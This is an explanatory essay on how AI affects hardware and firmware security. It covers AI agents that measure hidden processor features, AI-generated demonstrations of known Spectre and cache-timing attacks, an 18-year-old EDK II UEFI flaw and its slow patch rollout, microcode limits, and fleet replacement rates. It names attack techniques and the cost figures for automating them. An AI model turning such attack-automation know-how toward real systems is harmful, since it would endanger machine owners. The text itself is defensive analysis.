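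This is a sensible goal for most computers, but it is hard to reach. Rowhammer, Spectre and GhostWrite would still have to be fixed, because they need no physical presence. Some physical attacks also scale after the first success, as when an attacker takes one server apart and extracts an attestation key that works elsewhere. An AI that writes chip designs could insert the same trojan into every copy without access to a factory. For a data centre that holds valuable model weights, the number of machines an attacker can reach hardly matters, because one successful theft may be enough.

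### What AI can already do for attackers

Hardware attacks have been difficult partly because an attack that works on one processor often fails on another until an expert measures the new chip and adjusts the code. Results from 2026 suggest that this obstacle is shrinking.

*ProcReverser* uses a team of AI agents to measure hidden features of a processor, such as how its branch predictor works. On T-Head's C910, the agents answered correctly in 81.3% of single attempts. With five attempts per question, they answered 15 of 16 questions correctly at least once. They did about as well on a simulated processor whose settings the researchers had changed and concealed. On SiFive's P550, they reached conclusions on 23 of 26 properties, but some of these were partial, and there was no answer key to check any of them against.

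How the work was organised mattered a great deal. A single agent without the system's evidence checks was right only 17.5% of the time on the C910. The full team used a relatively light model, GLM-5.3-Flash, so a stronger model might do better. The researchers have not tested the system on Arm or x86 processors. Measuring a predictor is only the first stage of an attack, and defenders need the same measurements to check whether a Spectre defence works on a particular chip.

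*uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write working demonstrations of known attacks so that defenders could test their own machines. Its best success rates were 100% for the bounds-check variant of Spectre and 80% for a cache-timing attack. A successful demonstration cost $1.25 and took less than four minutes. At that price, versions for 1,000 different machines would cost $1,250.

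These attacks were already public, and the system drew on material prepared from working examples. In one comparison on an Arm server processor, a single agent without that material failed all ten attempts, while the full system succeeded in seven of ten. Success meant recovering at least half of the secret bytes. The language models were from 2024 and 2025, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

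The iPhone experiments by Xu and colleagues bear most directly on whether a defender can list every leak. Their agents found new ways for an ordinary app to observe system activity, and used them to work out which of 100 websites a person was visiting, with 96.7% accuracy. When the researchers excluded every channel that earlier studies had reported, accuracy fell only to 90.1%. So Apple could have closed every published channel and still left most of the attack intact. The study covered information that the operating system exposes, not caches or power, so it is only indirect evidence about hardware.

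None of the three systems found a new kind of hardware flaw, but they made existing expertise easier to apply. That alone weakens the reassuring argument that criminals ignore Spectre because exploiting it takes too much specialist work.

### What AI can already do for defenders

AI has made faster progress on proofs, where a checker can reject every mistake. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, and AI agents helped produce the proof of the xv6 kernel. The xv6 project added roughly 12,500 lines of proof a day, excluding the parts that other tools generated. The first seL4 proof grew by about 18,000 lines per person-year, so the xv6 project wrote about as much in a day and a half as one seL4 researcher did in a year. Line count is a crude measure, because an AI may write a longer proof than necessary, but the difference is far too large for that to explain it.

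The most relevant result for processors is the refinement proof of an out-of-order multicore design. AI agents wrote most of the proof, and few people would have attempted one that large by hand. Nobody sells that design, but a chip maker could apply the same approach to its next processor, and agents could do much of the slow work of finding invariants.

If this continues, AI should be able to remove most of the flaws that exist in a written design, such as GhostWrite, Zenbleed and many timing leaks. AI helps less when the missing fact is physical. A better prover cannot determine the Rowhammer threshold of the weakest cell in a shipment, or whether a factory changed the dopants in a few transistors. AI can help plan the tests and analyse any images they produce, but somebody still has to obtain the chips and examine them with instruments.

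Proving a design correct is more valuable for chips than for programs, because a company can patch a program after selling it but can't change a chip's circuits once they are made. The best time to find a mistake in a chip is therefore before it is made.

### The firmware fix that took months

A head start helps only if repairs reach machines before attackers do. A flaw in EDK II shows how long repairs can take to arrive. EDK II is open-source code from which most hardware makers build their UEFI firmware, the software that runs first when a computer starts. The flaw affects computers that load their operating system over a network, as servers often do during installation. An attacker who can reach the machine while it is loading can crash it, or run code on it if they know exactly which firmware it has.

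The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's researchers used the flaw in a laboratory to start an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot, which should have blocked it, was switched on. A verified kernel would not prevent this attack, because it happens before the kernel starts. In the timeline below, the dates of the code fix and the first vendor updates come from AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026).

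| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | The faulty calculation enters the code |
| May 2026 | Google's AI review system finds the flaw |
| Early September 2026 | An unreleased Anthropic model finds it independently |
| 15 October 2026 | The EDK II project adopts a fix |
| 22 October 2026 | The project publishes a warning and rates the flaw 9.5 out of 10 |
| 11 to 13 November 2026 | Dates of the server maker HPE's corrected firmware |
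| 1 December 2026 | Other corrected firmware is still arriving, model by model |

The flaw went unnoticed for 18 years. The source code was corrected about five months after Google found it, and HPE's first corrected firmware is dated four weeks after that. By December, at least six months after the discovery, the repair was still incomplete. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) says the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

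Anthropic's model found the flaw from the source code alone and wrote a fix, tests and versions of the fix for older releases, all of which the company's researchers checked. The long delay came from other steps. The affected part of EDK II had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, The Hacker News reports. Each manufacturer then has to build corrected firmware for each device model, and each owner has to install it. Faster AI would shorten only some of these steps.

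Attackers can use the same interval. Two companies' models found the flaw independently about four months apart, so a hostile group with a similar model might have found it too. Attack code has since appeared in three public repositories, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), although nobody had reported a real attack by early December.

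Software in general shows the same bottleneck, with AI currently finding flaws much faster than people are fixing them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 AI-discovered findings to the maintainers of the affected programs, who had patched 629 of them, about 12%. The eventual share should be higher, because some of the reports were recent and some may be false alarms.

The EDK II flaw was an ordinary programming error that let oversized messages overflow a fixed-size area of memory. Trying to prove the code memory-safe would have exposed it before release. Firmware is therefore one of the most promising places for defenders to use AI-written proofs, since it is software that a verified kernel has to rely on and that few people have wanted to maintain.

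### Which hardware flaws microcode can fix

Microcode updates are the quickest way to repair a processor that is already in use. They can change how the processor carries out some instructions and can restrict or switch off some features, but they cannot add circuits or repair a different chip.

| Flaw | Can microcode fix it? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Zenbleed | Yes | Nothing |
| StackWarp | Yes | Nothing |
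| Indirect Target Selection | In part | Changes to the operating system |
| EntrySign | In part | New firmware from the computer's manufacturer |
| Spectre's bounds-check variant | No | Fences or masks in every vulnerable program |
| GhostWrite | No, the chip has no updatable microcode | Switching off the vector extension |
| Repeating ciphertext in server memory | No | A new processor |
| Rowhammer | No, the weakness is in the memory chips | Better memory or a better memory controller |

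A defender's head start is most useful against flaws like those in the first two rows. If AI finds such a bug early, the manufacturer can fix it on machines worldwide without replacing any of them, once their owners install an update.

### How long flawed silicon stays in service

When only a new chip will do, the delay depends on how often owners replace their machines. Suppose every machine in a fleet has the flaw and the owner replaces a share r of the fleet each year with corrected machines. If the oldest machines go first, the last flawed one leaves after 1/r years. If machines leave at random, for example because they break down, the share still flawed after t years is

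(1 − r)^t

The table shows both cases, counting from the day corrected chips go on sale.

| Replaced each year | Oldest first: all gone | At random: half gone | At random: 90% gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 6.6 years | 22 years |
| 20% | 5 years | 3.1 years | 10 years |
| One third | 3 years | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |

The manufacturer also needs time to design and produce a corrected chip, and every machine bought in the meantime has the flaw. If that takes two years, an owner who replaces 20% of the fleet each year, oldest first, will have flawed machines for seven years after the discovery. If researchers found one such flaw every three years, the fleet would contain an average of 7/3, or about 2.3, known flaws that nobody could patch. Better AI might increase that number at first by finding old flaws sooner. Proofs completed before manufacture would reduce it, but only as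 fast as new machines replaced old ones.

An owner can do much better by first replacing the machines that handle the most sensitive work. If those make up 5% of the fleet, replacing 20% of the fleet a year covers them in three months. The remaining flawed machines can run programs that trust each other, so that a leak between programs does little harm. This works for a company that controls its own data centre, but not for phones, routers and industrial controllers that nobody manages centrally.

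These delays limit what defenders could achieve with a short lead over hostile AI. In two years, they could fix a lot of firmware and microcode and prove a lot of software correct. But even if corrected processors went on sale on the first day, an owner replacing 20% of the fleet each year would still have at least 60% of the old processors after two years.
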